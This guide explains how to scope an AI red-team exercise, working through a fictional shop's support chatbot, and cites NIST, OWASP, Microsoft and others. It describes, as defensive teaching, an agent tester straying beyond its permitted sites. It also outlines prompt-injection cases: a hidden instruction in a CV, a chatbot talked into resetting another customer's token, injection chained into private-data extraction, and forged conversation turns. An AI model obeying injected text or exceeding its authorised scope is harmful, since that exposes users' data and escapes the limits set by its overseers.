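# What to include in the scope of an AI red-team exercise: client-side controls, API routes and model behaviour

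## How a request reaches an AI model, and what red teaming tests

An AI red-team exercise is an authorised attempt to make an AI product fail in the ways a real attacker or a careless user might. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes it as structured testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of its developers. Every exercise needs a scope, a written statement of the parts, routes and methods it includes and excludes. It also needs rules of engagement, the agreed limits on how testers may act, including what they must not touch and when they must stop.

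The product under test combines a large language model (LLM), which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, with the web pages, servers, databases and filters that the operating company puts around it. All of these contribute to the attack surface, which is every point where an attacker can send something to the system or read something from it. A practical way to find those points is to follow one message from a customer's screen to the model and back.

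### A shop's support chatbot

A fictional online shop has 200,000 customers and a support chatbot. Customers open the chatbot on a web page or in a mobile app, and both send messages to the same chat API (application programming interface), an address on the shop's server that accepts requests from other programs. The shop rents its model from an AI company. It has also built an order-lookup tool, which returns an order's contents, status and delivery address, and a collection of help articles, some written by staff and some supplied by manufacturers. An input filter checks customers' messages, and an output filter checks the model's answers.

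Real products look much like this. Include Security's *LLMs in Applications*, a security consultancy's guide to planning such tests, works through a support chatbot that reads public help documents and can also reset a customer's access token. The consultancy advises starting from what the model can access and assuming that anyone who can talk to the model can in some way reach the same data and functions. By that reasoning, the shop's help articles are a minor concern because they are already public, but the order-lookup tool is a serious one.

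### One message, from the screen to the model and back

A customer types "Where is my order?" into the web page. The page's code checks that the message is under 500 characters, adds the conversation so far, and sends both to the chat API. This code runs on the customer's own device, so she can read and change it. She can also skip the page and write to the server herself with an HTTP client, a small program for sending web requests. This is called direct API access. The 500-character limit is therefore a client-side control, a restriction enforced only by code running on the user's device, and it limits only customers who use the page unmodified.

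The message then crosses a trust boundary, where data from people the operator has no reason to trust enters a part of the system that relies on it. The shop's server has to check everything again there. It verifies the customer's login, works out which account the request belongs to, and can reject an overlong message even if the page allowed it. These checks are server-side controls, which the operator's machines enforce regardless of what the client sends.

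Next the server assembles the prompt, the text that the model will read. The system prompt comes first and holds the operator's standing instructions, such as "help with orders and returns, and discuss nothing else". The server then adds passages from help articles that seem to match the question, followed by the earlier conversation and the new message. The shop controls the system prompt. Anyone who can edit a help article, which here includes the manufacturers, controls the passages, and the customer controls the rest.

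The input filter reads the new message and either lets it through or rejects it. Products differ in how many such checks they have and where they put them. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a software library for building these checks, in which one check inspects the user's message before the model runs and another filters retrieved passages before they enter the prompt. The library can also check tool calls, though NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* notes that input and output checks are the most common. The shop checks only input and output, so nothing screens the manufacturers' articles before they enter the prompt.

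Once the prompt reaches the model, nothing enforces the distinction between the shop's text and everyone else's. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. With a properly built query, a database never runs what a visitor types into a form as a command. An LLM can't separate commands from data in this way, because it predicts the next token, or piece of text, from all the text so far, and no part of that text is inherently an instruction or inherently data. The model can therefore follow text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from the operator, which is called prompt injection. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. In the shop, a manufacturer's manual could contain such a sentence. He thinks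 it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate the problem.

The model needs the order record to answer the customer, but it does not open the database itself. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the usual loop. The model generates a message addressed to a tool. A program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, then the model runs again. This repeats until the model generates a message that ends its turn. The tool call is text that the shop's server may or may not act on, and anything in the prompt, including the customer's own words, may have influenced it. The second trust boundary is therefore between the model's output and the order database.

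The server's actions at that boundary matter more than the model's behaviour. Include Security's example chatbot has an instruction in its system prompt to let users reset only their own token. A user says that another customer has asked for a reset, and the model resets that customer's token and gives the user the new one. The consultancy prefers to give the model no access to such functions and have it tell users how to do the reset themselves. Where the model must have access, it should fill in only the content of the request, and the user's own login should go in a part of the request that the model cannot change. The account system then refuses anything the user could not have done alone. For the shop, the order-lookup tool should take the customer's identity from her login and never from the model's text. David C advises designers to measure the harm from prompt injection as the worst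 that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the tools.

The finished answer passes the output filter and crosses one more boundary when it returns to the customer's device. Include Security treats an LLM as a trust boundary in both directions, because a person who can steer the model's input can also steer its output. If the web page interprets the answer as web code, an attacker may get the model to produce a script that runs in the browser. The page should show the answer strictly as text, as it would a stranger's comment.

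Security engineers draw this kind of path as a data-flow diagram and search it for threats, often using STRIDE, a checklist that predates LLMs. Shostack + Associates' *PHANTOM-B* offers a companion checklist for threats specific to LLMs. It covers only the front end and the model, and the firm leaves the whole system, including those two parts, to the traditional analysis. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* argues for analysing conventional and LLM-specific threats together because an attacker can combine them in a single campaign. An attack on the shop's order lookup, for example, would begin with words typed to a chatbot and succeed because of a missing permission check.

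### Why the conversation travels with every message

Suppose the customer now asks, "Can you send it somewhere else?" Many model APIs keep no memory between requests, so the model can work out what "it" means only if the prompt includes the earlier exchange. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that the interface is stateless and that developers always send the full conversation history. OpenAI's developer guide likewise describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless. With such an API, a chat is a series of separate requests, each longer than the last because it includes the earlier messages.

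Both companies can also store the conversation history themselves. OpenAI's service can store a conversation under an identifier or link a new request to an earlier response, and it keeps response objects for 30 days by default. This changes little about what the model processes, since OpenAI still bills all the earlier text in a linked chain as input. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, where a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request.

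The transcript therefore has to be stored somewhere, and an operator can choose the AI company's servers, its own servers or the customer's device. The shop's developers chose the device so that they would not need a database. The web page and the app send the whole conversation back with each new message, and the server passes it on to the model. A customer who edits her copy can therefore forge earlier turns, and the model cannot detect the change. Anthropic's documentation states that earlier assistant turns need not have come from its model, and OpenAI also lets developers supply such turns, because they have legitimate uses, such as showing the model an example of a good answer.

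### What the message roles are for

Each message in the prompt has a role, a label that indicates to the model who it comes from. The common roles are system, user, assistant and tool. OpenAI adds a "developer" role for companies that build on its models and reserves "system" for itself. The shop's standing instructions would therefore go in a developer message for OpenAI's models and in the system field for Anthropic's. "System prompt" refers to both here.

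Roles also settle conflicts. In OpenAI's scheme system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages, while assistant and tool messages carry no authority of their own. A help article that arrives as a tool result should therefore inform the answer without directing it. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally, with tool messages as the lowest rank. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the answers that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the most trusted. Then:

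- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one answer lies in both sets;
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise.

Each role's instructions in turn narrow the answers the model may give. If a role's instructions would rule out every remaining answer, the model should ignore them. For example, a shop's system prompt might forbid giving out other people's addresses. If a customer asks for a reply in Spanish, the model can follow both instructions and should reply in Spanish. If she asks for a neighbour's address, it should follow the shop's instruction, because it can't follow both.

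That is the intended behaviour, but developers can only train a model towards it. Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained the company's GPT-5-Mini on conflicting instructions that a second model kept rewriting to make it fail. They then had people attack the original and trained versions, adapting their attacks as they went. The share of cases in which the model kept to the higher-ranked instruction rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, but the trained model still failed in nearly 12% of cases. Because the testers were trying to break the model, that figure is a poor guide to the failure rate with ordinary customers. It is more relevant to a determined customer, who can keep trying. On one test of conflicts between system and developer messages, the score stayed at 0.86 after training.

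OpenAI specifies that the application sets each role label and that the model never generates it, so a label is only as reliable as the server code that attaches it.

### Safety training and guardrails

Safety training and guardrails both keep a model from giving harmful answers, and people often confuse them. In safety training, the model's developer adjusts the model itself before release so that it tends to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets round this training or the operator's instructions. A guardrail is a filter or instruction around the model meant to block harmful inputs, outputs or actions. The shop's three guardrails are its two filters and the restrictions in its system prompt.

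The difference matters to a tester because safety training stays with the model wherever it runs, while a filter works only on traffic that passes through it. In Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, an application sends its request to a guardrail service, which checks the input, gets the model's answer and checks that too before returning it. If another program in the shop calls the model at a different address, those checks never run. Filters are easier to change, though, since an operator can rewrite a rule the same afternoon but few can retrain a rented model.

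Filters and system prompts run on the operator's side, so a customer cannot delete them the way she can delete the page's character limit. They are still much weaker than a permission check. A check that compares an order's owner with the logged-in customer gives the same result however she phrases her request, while the result of a guardrail that interprets language may change with the wording. If only a line in the system prompt stops customers from seeing each other's orders, the shop has a guardrail-only defence, a design in which guardrails are the only protection against an attack.

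### What red teaming tests, and what other tests answer

Companies buy several kinds of test for AI products, sometimes under the wrong name. They differ most clearly in the question each one answers.

| Activity | Question it answers | Limit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI red-team exercise | How could an attacker or a careless user make this product do harm? | The routes and methods in the scope |
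| Penetration test | Can someone defeat this system's security features? | The systems and constraints agreed beforehand |
| Safety benchmark | How often does this model respond unsafely to a fixed set of prompts? | The harms its makers had in mind |
| Bug bounty | What will outsiders find if the operator pays for valid reports? | Whatever the outsiders chose to examine |

AI red teaming is hardest to separate from penetration testing. NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes assessors working under specific constraints to circumvent or defeat a system's security features. That would cover the shop's login and order database, but not obviously a chatbot that invents a refund policy for a confused but well-meaning customer, since no security feature has failed. An AI red team would count the invented policy as a finding. The older meaning of "red team" adds to the confusion. NIST's *red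 team exercise* entry describes a simulated attack on an organisation's missions or business processes, meant to assess the whole organisation's security. Practitioners disagree about how much conventional security testing an AI red team should take on. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from an open security project, treats penetration testing as a separate strategy but recommends combining the two for products whose models use tools.

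In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on more than 80 operations at Microsoft and argue that a red team can look for new harms, while a benchmark can measure only those already defined. They also distinguish a model from the system built on it. An attack that works on the bare model may fail against the product, and a team that ignores the input filters and databases will probably miss weaknesses that an attacker would use. One operation exposed a flaw that no set of prompts scored one answer at a time would have revealed. They used prompt injection to discover a product's internal functions, got the model to write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private user data.

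Red teams count results, as benchmarks do. A model may refuse a request once and comply the next time, so OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to repeat each attack. They can then report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. The guide also tells them to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production, and to send attacks to the system's API rather than straight to the model, so that the test includes the filters. For the shop, a rate measured on the rented model alone would describe the AI company's product and leave out the order-lookup tool that makes the chatbot worth attacking.

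## Deciding what is in scope

Some organisations test only the model, and for a few of them that is the right choice. Others have testers attack the web application and treat the model as one component among many, and some want both in a single exercise. An organisation has to choose before testing starts, because the written scope also gives the testers permission to attack.

Official guidance leaves the choice of scope open. NIST's glossary refers to weaknesses in an AI system but doesn't list the system's parts. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), a handbook from the security non-profit behind the AI Exchange, relays further NIST advice that planners should settle which stage of the product's life they are testing, whether the risk lies in the model, the infrastructure or the wider ecosystem, and where the risk comes from. Two planners could settle all of these points and still choose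 very different scopes.

### Testing the model's behaviour

In the narrowest kind of exercise, testers talk to the model and try to get harmful or false answers from it. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that the field relies far too heavily on this kind of test. They say testers should use it to find the limits of what the model can do, produce unusual cases that expose unexpected behaviour, and discover the model's own risks before they appear in real use.

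The case for this scope is strongest at a company that develops models. A fault in the model passes to every product that uses it, and a customer such as the shop can't repair it from outside. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) describe and then reject a more general argument for keeping AI red-teaming separate from cybersecurity. Its supporters hold that AI systems differ in kind from ordinary software, so each should have a red team that concentrates on its own problems. They want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate bug bounties. They also fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

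Testing a chatbot through conversation can expose harms that involve no attacker. OWASP describes a red team that asked a car manufacturer's Japanese chatbot about legal blood alcohol limits. When asked in English, the chatbot gave the limits of English-speaking countries, which were wrong for a driver in Japan. No login or permission check had failed, and a tester looking only for security faults would have had little reason to ask in two languages.

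A tester can't tell from conversation alone how much an answer matters. Sinha and colleagues repeat a common criticism of jailbreak research, that researchers pursue small gains in attack success rate and ignore easier ways to get the same material, such as a web search. The shop has a similar problem. If a tester persuades the chatbot to request a stranger's order, the order-lookup tool has to be in scope for her to learn whether the request causes a data breach or only appears in the transcript.

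### Testing the application around the model

Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, starts from the application. He heads consulting services at SpecterOps, a security firm that sells such tests. He observes that most organisations rent a model, as the shop does, rather than build one, and connect it to their own systems, sometimes including email and customer records. He says he mostly finds old mistakes there. Companies in a hurry give the chatbot wider permissions than it needs, skip the review before launch, and later discover how much it can access.

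An attacker can then proceed much as he would have before LLMs. He takes over one identity (the account of a person or a program), checks what it can access, steals a token and moves to the next system. Van Tuyl's example is the Salesloft Drift incident. Attackers compromised one environment and stole OAuth tokens, which let one service act inside another on a customer's behalf. They used the tokens to reach further systems and the sensitive data in them, and did not need to trick the model. OWASP similarly notes that the attacks on Microsoft's Copilot that researchers presented at the 2024 Black Hat conference relied largely on weak search permissions.

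Van Tuyl offers experience and cases but no counts, and a firm that specialises in access faults will tend to find them. He also takes model behaviour seriously, calling prompt injection the biggest new element of the work and comparing it to social engineering, where an attacker persuades a person to do something unwise. His other example, an attack on the coding tool Cline, combined prompt injection with a weakness in software distribution. He attributes the danger to letting a system both read untrusted content and take actions. A team that tested only one of these abilities could easily miss it.

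### Testing the whole system

Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University and its Software Engineering Institute, argue for testing the model and the ordinary code together because a red team's purpose is to imitate an attacker. Attackers look for the easiest path, whether it runs through the model or the code, so a team confined to one of the two doesn't imitate a real attacker.

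They also observe that components that are safe individually can be unsafe together, and that insecure components can make up a secure system if the right controls surround them. The second observation may be the more useful one for the shop. The shop can accept that prompt injection sometimes works on the model if the server blocks the harm, but only a test of the model and the server together can show whether it does.

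Sinha and colleagues use a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones, which partly measures how far the two kinds of testing have drifted apart. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and none of the conventional papers did. The AI papers reported no scanning for ordinary weaknesses and no planning stage before the exercise. Some of this gap follows from how the reviewers sorted the papers, and published papers are a poor guide to commercial work like Van Tuyl's, but neither point explains the missing planning stage as easily.

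People who favour a whole-system test disagree about where the system ends. Majumdar and colleagues propose the widest scope, with red teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. The team would ask at inception whether the product needs AI at all, and check at retirement what personal data survives in old backups. These are good questions, but the shop would do better to raise them in its design reviews, because a tester with a browser and two weeks can't answer most of them. Majumdar and colleagues also concede that security methods may not transfer well to systems whose behaviour is probabilistic, and that much of the software for tracing a fault across components has yet to be built.

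OWASP's four areas are easier to turn into a plan:

- **Model:** the answers that the rented model gives, including biased and harmful ones, and where the model came from.
- **Implementation:** the system prompt, the filters and the help articles that the server adds to the prompt.
- **System:** the order-lookup tool, the servers, the stored data and the outside software they depend on.
- **Runtime:** what happens when people and other programs rely on the answers, for example when a support worker honours a refund that the chatbot invented.

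The first version of the Japan AI Safety Institute's red-teaming guide also covers both levels in one exercise. It has one step for attacks with individual prompts and a later step for attacks on the entire LLM system.

For a finished product such as the shop's, the arguments for testing the whole system are stronger than those for concentrating on the model. However, Sinha's and Majumdar's papers both argue a position, and neither compares exercises of different scope on the same product. A company that releases a model without an application has good reason to concentrate on the model. So does a shop that has changed only its model, provided that it tests the new model inside the product.

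### What a wide scope costs

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming consumes a lot of resources, and they suggest estimating beforehand what each asset is worth and how likely an attack on it is. OWASP similarly advises testing chatbots that face customers, handle sensitive data or trigger business actions before simple text classifiers, and says an organisation new to red teaming should start small.

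A wide scope also doesn't require equal effort everywhere. The shop might have 20 tester-days and spend them like this:

| Part of the work | Days |
|---|---|
| Order-lookup tool and its permission checks | 6 |
| Harmful, false or off-topic answers | 5 |
| Chat API, web page and app | 4 |
| Help articles as a source of prompt injection | 3 |
| Everything else in scope | 2 |

Other splits would be reasonable, as long as the parts that share two days stay in scope, so that a tester who notices something odd there may follow it up.

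A second complaint is that few testers have all the necessary skills. Majumdar and colleagues cite research that found most employees who did red teaming had limited knowledge of languages, culture, history, law or ethics. Sinha and colleagues recommend bringing in specialists according to the harm being tested, such as psychologists for effects on mental health and virologists for whether the model helps with weapons. The shop needs only a web security tester, someone with experience of prompt injection, and a customer-service manager who knows the refund policy well enough to recognise when the model has made one up.

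Part of the work will repeat the shop's last penetration test, since OWASP's "system" area includes ordinary attacks on servers and data stores. The shop can limit the repetition by giving the testers the old report. They can accept its results for anything that behaves the same with or without a chatbot, such as the password-change page, but they should retest any system that the chatbot or its tools now call. For example, the order database may have passed last year because only the shop's website could query it, but now the order-lookup tool queries it too. If the shop has never had a penetration test, it should probably buy one first, because OWASP warns that AI red teaming has limited value in an organisation without sound software security.

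People who work on model safety raise the most important objection to a mixed exercise, which is that access faults may crowd out harmful answers because they are much easier to report. A tester can prove with one screenshot that she opened someone else's order. To show that the chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice, she has to repeat the question many times and then persuade the shop that the failure rate is too high. OWASP recognises this difficulty, noting that results for generative AI aren't simply pass or fail. The five days set aside in the table for testing answers should therefore be kept for that work, even if the chat API turns out to have many vulnerabilities.

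### One joint team or two coordinated teams

Sinha and colleagues want conventional and AI red teaming to merge. A conventional red team would add AI specialists, or an AI red team would add security specialists, and either team would use cybersecurity's existing planning methods, reporting rules and tools. They point out that conventional red teams expanded in the same way to cover the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

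OWASP is less insistent and accepts that some expert teams may handle bias and toxicity while others handle backdoors or evasion of controls. Its survey of five unnamed AI organisations includes both combined and separate arrangements. One organisation has combined security and responsible-AI work since 2018 and tests both base models and applications. Another has an AI red team that runs simulations alongside the traditional security teams.

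When two teams split the work, the weak point is the handover between them. Suppose the language specialists find that the chatbot will request any order number a customer types. They don't know whether the server would refuse, so they rate the finding as minor. Meanwhile, the security team finds that the order database accepts every request from the order-lookup tool, but considers this acceptable because customers can't call the tool themselves. Together, the findings mean that a customer could look up other people's orders through the chatbot, but neither report would raise concern by itself.

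A joint team is more likely to put the halves together, and it is the sensible choice for the shop, which has one product and 20 days. A large company with dozens of products may need two teams because it can't find enough people who do both jobs well. Majumdar and colleagues want such teams to exchange results in both directions, using what they know about the product to choose what to try on the model, and re-examining the product each time they find a new fault in the model. In practice, the teams could share one list of findings and one set of test accounts, and work together for the last few days on attacks that need both kinds of skill.

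### A test for each part

The team usually has to agree the scope before it knows the product well. OWASP AI Exchange puts setting objectives and scope first and finding the attack surface later. OWASP's newer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, a draft opened for public comment in 2026, has the same order. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it, the manual's eight phases start with planning and scoping, followed by reconnaissance, and testers wait until the third phase to map every point where someone can reach or influence the system. They will therefore find parts that nobody listed, so they need a rule for deciding whether those parts are in scope.

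A workable rule has two conditions. First, an attacker can reach the part, either directly or by getting the model to reach it for him. Second, a change there can alter at least one of these:

- what the model is told;
- what the model may do;
- which safeguard runs;
- who sees the output.

A part is in scope only if it meets both conditions. The first alone would include every page on the shop's website, and the second alone would include a settings file that no outsider can touch. "Attacker" here includes careless customers, because OWASP asks red teams to consider affected users as well as adversaries.

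Two more details about the shop help in applying the rule. Customers can type a delivery note at checkout, which the shop stores in the order record, and support staff can read past chats on an internal dashboard.

| Part | How an attacker reaches it | What a change there could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Web page and app code | Edits the copy on his own device | What the model is told |
| Help articles | Supplies one as a manufacturer | What the model is told |
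| Delivery notes | Types one at checkout | What the model is told |
| Order-lookup tool | Gets the model to call it | What the model may do, and who sees an order |
| Input and output filters | Sends messages through them | Which safeguard runs |
| Staff dashboard | Writes a chat that staff later open | Who sees the output |

All six parts are in scope. The delivery notes are included because, when the chatbot looks up an order, the note enters the prompt along with the delivery address. They are the easiest part to overlook because they look like plain data and are separate from the chat window.

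**The provider's hosted model.** Every customer message reaches the rented model, and the model's behaviour affects everything the chatbot does, so it meets both conditions. But the shop doesn't own the provider's servers and can't authorise anyone to attack them. The scope should therefore include the model as it responds through the shop's product, and exclude the provider's servers and other customers. Sinha and colleagues note that leading providers' usage policies often don't protect good-faith security research, so the provider could close the shop's account after a burst of jailbreak attempts. The shop should get the provider's written agreement before testing.

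**The training pipeline.** The pipeline is out of scope while the shop rents a finished model, because no customer of the shop can reach the data that trained it. It comes into scope if the shop starts to fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on past chats. Any customer could then write text that the model will learn from, and Majumdar and colleagues list such poisoning of training data among the risks that a red team should examine. The testers should work on a separate copy of the model, since a poisoned one may be hard to fix.

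If the chatbot has no payment tool and receives no payment data, nothing on the public payment page affects it, so the page belongs in the penetration test rather than the AI red-team exercise. The testers should still check that the two are unconnected. If customers use one login for both, an attacker might use a fault on the payment page to take over a customer's session and then ask the chatbot about her orders. The shared login would then be in scope, though the card form would not.

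The rule determines only whether a part belongs in the exercise. The time it deserves depends on the likely harm, and the severity of any weakness there is a matter for the final report.

### What bug bounties include

Companies often model their scope on another organisation's bug-bounty rules. This can mislead them, because those rules may treat jailbreaks separately from ordinary security faults, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's do.

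| Report | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that produces rude or easily found text | Outside the Safety Bug Bounty | Outside the public bug bounty, with an email address for reports |
| Universal jailbreak | Private programme for biology, with a $50,000 reward | Separate Model Safety Bug Bounty |
| Access to data or functions beyond the user's permissions | Security Bug Bounty | Public bug bounty for infrastructure and code |

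A universal jailbreak is a technique that reliably gets a model to answer any forbidden question. Anthropic pays for ones that defeat its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its models against requests for forbidden answers. OpenAI offers a reward for ones that defeat a set biosafety challenge, and in 2026 it doubled that reward from $25,000 to $50,000. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty also accepts cases where an AI agent does something harmful, if the harm is plausible and material. OpenAI may reward flaws outside its listed categories case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a definite fix.

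These boundaries suit a company that takes reports from the whole world. If OpenAI paid for every rude answer, reviewing the reports would take up most of its time. The shop has hired a handful of people and can tell them which answers it cares about. If it copied Anthropic's exclusion of "model content and responses", its testers could not use the five days reserved for them, and the invented refund policy would be out of scope.

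Separate programmes can also split the reporting of a single attack. OpenAI's safety programme handles prompt injections that make an agent act harmfully, while its security programme handles access beyond a user's permissions. An attack on the shop's order lookup would involve both. The shop should collect all findings at a single address and decide afterwards who will fix each one. If its testers find a universal jailbreak in the rented model, the shop should forward the report to the AI company, and the scope document should name the person who sends it.

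### Writing the scope document

OWASP asks that a scope list the models and systems under test, the types of test, and the areas or activities that are off limits. The shop's document needs a little more than this because its testers will work on a live business that relies on other companies' equipment.

| Entry | What the shop might write |
|---|---|
| Attackers to imitate | A curious customer; a fraudster with two accounts; a dishonest manufacturer; a careless customer |
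| Routes | Every way of reaching the model, including direct API access |
| Accounts | Two customer accounts and one manufacturer account, with invented orders |
| Third parties | Written permission from the AI company and the hosting company |
| Exclusions | The card form, the AI company's servers and real customers' accounts, each with a reason |
| Data | Keep the least evidence that proves a fault, and delete it by an agreed date |
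| Stop conditions | Real customer data appears, a real person receives a message, or the service slows down |
| Contact | One named person with the authority to halt the test at any hour |

Scoping starts with the attackers because the rest of the scope depends on them. Sinha and colleagues recommend describing each attacker's goals, resources and usual methods, using evidence of real attacks where the organisation has any. "A fraudster with two ordinary accounts who wants other people's addresses" is more useful to a tester than "a hacker" because it suggests what to try. Testers need two accounts for this so they can use one to ask for orders that belong to the other, without putting real customers' data at risk.

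The shop must also decide how much to tell the testers. Testers with no inside knowledge see what an outsider sees, but they may spend half their time working out how the product fits together. OWASP suggests that products with deep connections to other business systems may benefit more from giving testers some inside knowledge, or from an assumed-breach test, in which testers start with access that an attacker would first have to gain. The shop could give its testers the system prompt and the description of the order-lookup tool on the first day. The report should include the fact that they had this information, because an outsider would need longer to reach the same result.

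Testers can easily forget to get permission from third parties when the connection is only a few lines of code. OpenAI's bounty rules require anyone who tests risks from MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, to follow the terms of service of every third party involved. The shop's document should also require testers to follow the terms of its hosting company and its manufacturers. A tester may plant a harmless instruction in the shop's own copy of a manual, but may not break into the manufacturer's website to change the original.

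The scope should cover data handling and stop conditions together. Suppose the chatbot shows a tester a real customer's address, even though the test uses invented orders. She should stop, record just enough to prove the fault, and call the contact. Collecting more addresses would add to the harm and teach her little more about the fault. The shop's security staff also need to know when the test is running, or they may mistake it for a real attack and shut the chatbot down. If the exercise is meant to test whether they notice, which OWASP allows as part of the scope, only the contact and one or two managers should know.

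Sinha and colleagues expect the host organisation to give testers reasonable legal protection and to let them publish their findings after a grace period. In return, the testers must act in good faith, stay within the agreed limits and follow the agreed disclosure rules. If the exercise includes disturbing material, the testers also need protection from it and support afterwards. This matters less for a shop than for a company whose testers read violent or abusive text all day.

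Written rules aren't enough when an AI agent does the testing, because a rule that exists only in the agent's prompt is in effect a guardrail-only defence for the exercise itself. A human tester who reads "don't touch the manufacturers' websites" knows she could lose her job or face prosecution if she ignores it. An agent has no such reason to comply, and it might follow a link in a help article and start testing the site it leads to.

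The limits therefore have to be set outside the agent. The network should let it connect only to addresses on an approved list, and its passwords should open only the test accounts. A cap on the number of requests keeps it from overloading the chatbot, and the named contact needs a switch that cuts the agent off regardless of what it is doing. Sinha and colleagues recommend building logging and safety controls into red-team tools for everyone who uses them. Before the exercise starts, someone should test the switch and check that the agent can't open an address outside the list.

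## Finding every route to the model

The shop's scope document requires a test of every way to reach the model, but nobody at the shop has a list of them. The product manager knows about the web page and the mobile app. The developers can name a few more, and there may be others that no current employee remembers. Each of these is a route, a complete path that a request can take to the model. Two routes can lead to the same model through different safeguards, so a test result from one may not hold for the other.

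### Listing the routes

Companies keep plenty of records that mention routes, but they keep them for other purposes, and every kind of record has gaps.

| Where to look | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture documents | Routes that the developers planned | Anything they added later in a hurry |
| Observed app traffic | Addresses that the page and app contact | Features the tester didn't use; calls between servers |
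| Published API descriptions | Requests that the API officially accepts | Undocumented requests that also work |
| Host records | Names of the company's machines | Machines without a listed name; what runs on each one |
| Older versions of the app and API | Addresses that the current app has stopped using | Routes that never had a public app |
| Deployment settings | Staging systems | Copies in a developer's personal cloud account |
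| Contracts and issued keys | Partner integrations | Anyone to whom a partner has passed its access |
| Network scans and hosting bills | Self-hosted model servers | Servers that were off that day, or on someone's laptop |

The testers can start with the architecture documents and an hour with the developers. The most useful question to ask the developers is which programs have a key to the model, because the architecture diagram may predate the shop's last three features.

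Next, a tester uses the web page and the app while a proxy, a program between her device and the internet, records every request. She should press every button with each kind of account, because if manufacturers have a chat window that customers never see, a recording from a customer account will miss it. The proxy also can't record traffic between two servers, so a partner's requests to the shop won't appear.

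Many APIs come with a description in a standard format such as OpenAPI, which lists the addresses that accept requests and the fields each one expects. The testers should compare this list with the recorded traffic to find undocumented requests. An address that appears only in the description may belong to a feature that the shop removed from the page without switching off the server code behind it.

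Certificate transparency logs are public records of the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. Most certificates name the hosts they cover, so a host called "chat-staging" is easy to spot. However, a wildcard certificate covers every name directly under a domain without listing any of them, and a server with no certificate never appears in the logs. The shop's own domain-name records list some of the hosts that the logs miss.

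Companies usually have a good reason to keep old versions and staging systems running. The shop keeps an old version of its chat API for customers who haven't updated the app. Its developers also need a staging host, a copy of the product for testing changes before release, and they have filled it with real orders to make the tests realistic.

Finding partner integrations takes more asking around. Suppose a parcel company has put the shop's chatbot on its tracking page. The contract shows that the partnership exists, and the shop's list of issued keys shows whether the partner's access still works a year after the contract ended, but neither shows whether the parcel company has given the key to a contractor.

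The shop can use the AI company's invoice to check that its list of routes is complete. Every request to the rented model uses a key and costs money, so if the known routes account for only 90% of the month's requests, something else is sending the rest. This check works best when each route has its own key, and it won't detect models that the shop hosts itself.

Nobody can prove that a list of routes is complete, but the testers can reasonably stop looking when another source adds nothing new and the invoice contains no unexplained requests. They should apply the two-part inclusion test to each route they find, and confirm who owns a server before sending it anything.

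### Servers that nobody listed

A developer can install an open model on a company server in an afternoon, so self-hosted model servers are especially easy to leave off the list. In 2026 Intruder, a company that sells scans for exposed systems, searched the internet for them. The Hacker News published Intruder's article on the results as a contribution from a business partner.

Intruder used certificate transparency logs to collect just over 2 million hosts, with 1 million exposed services. Some of the hosts ran Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machines. Intruder sent "Hello" to every Ollama server that listed a connected model. About 1,600 of more than 5,200 servers (31%) answered without requiring a login. Across all the servers, Intruder counted 518 models that forwarded requests to well-known commercial ones, which a stranger could use at the server owner's expense.

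The scan also found more than 90 exposed installations of tools for building AI agents, in sectors including government and finance. One revealed the entire logic of a company's chatbot. The software hid stored passwords from visitors, but Intruder believes an attacker could still have used the tools connected to them. Intruder blames default settings for much of the problem, because many of these projects don't require a login until someone enables it.

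Intruder profits when companies worry about exposed servers, and its article ends by recommending its product. It also claims that AI infrastructure was worse than any other software it had investigated, but gives no figures for the other software. The 31% is a share of only the servers that had already shown an outsider their list of models, so it can't be used to estimate how many of all Ollama servers, or of company AI systems in general, lack a login. Some of the servers may belong to hobbyists, or to researchers who leave them open as bait.

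Even so, 1,600 open servers are enough reason for the shop to spend an hour scanning its own addresses. Intruder's researchers went no further than "Hello" because they thought exploring strangers' systems would be wrong. The shop's testers have permission to look further, but only on the shop's own servers.

### Sending the same tests down every route

Once the testers have a list, they send the same few requests down every route and record which safeguards act. The aim at this stage is to learn whether each safeguard is present at all, so the requests can be simple and harmless. Five are enough for the shop:

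1. An ordinary question about an order, to prove that the route works. Without it, a broken route looks like a well-protected one.
2. The same question without a login.
3. A quick burst of ordinary questions, slightly above the agreed rate limit.
4. A message containing an invented word that the shop has added to the input filter's list of blocked terms.
5. A request that the model repeat a second invented word, which only the output filter blocks.

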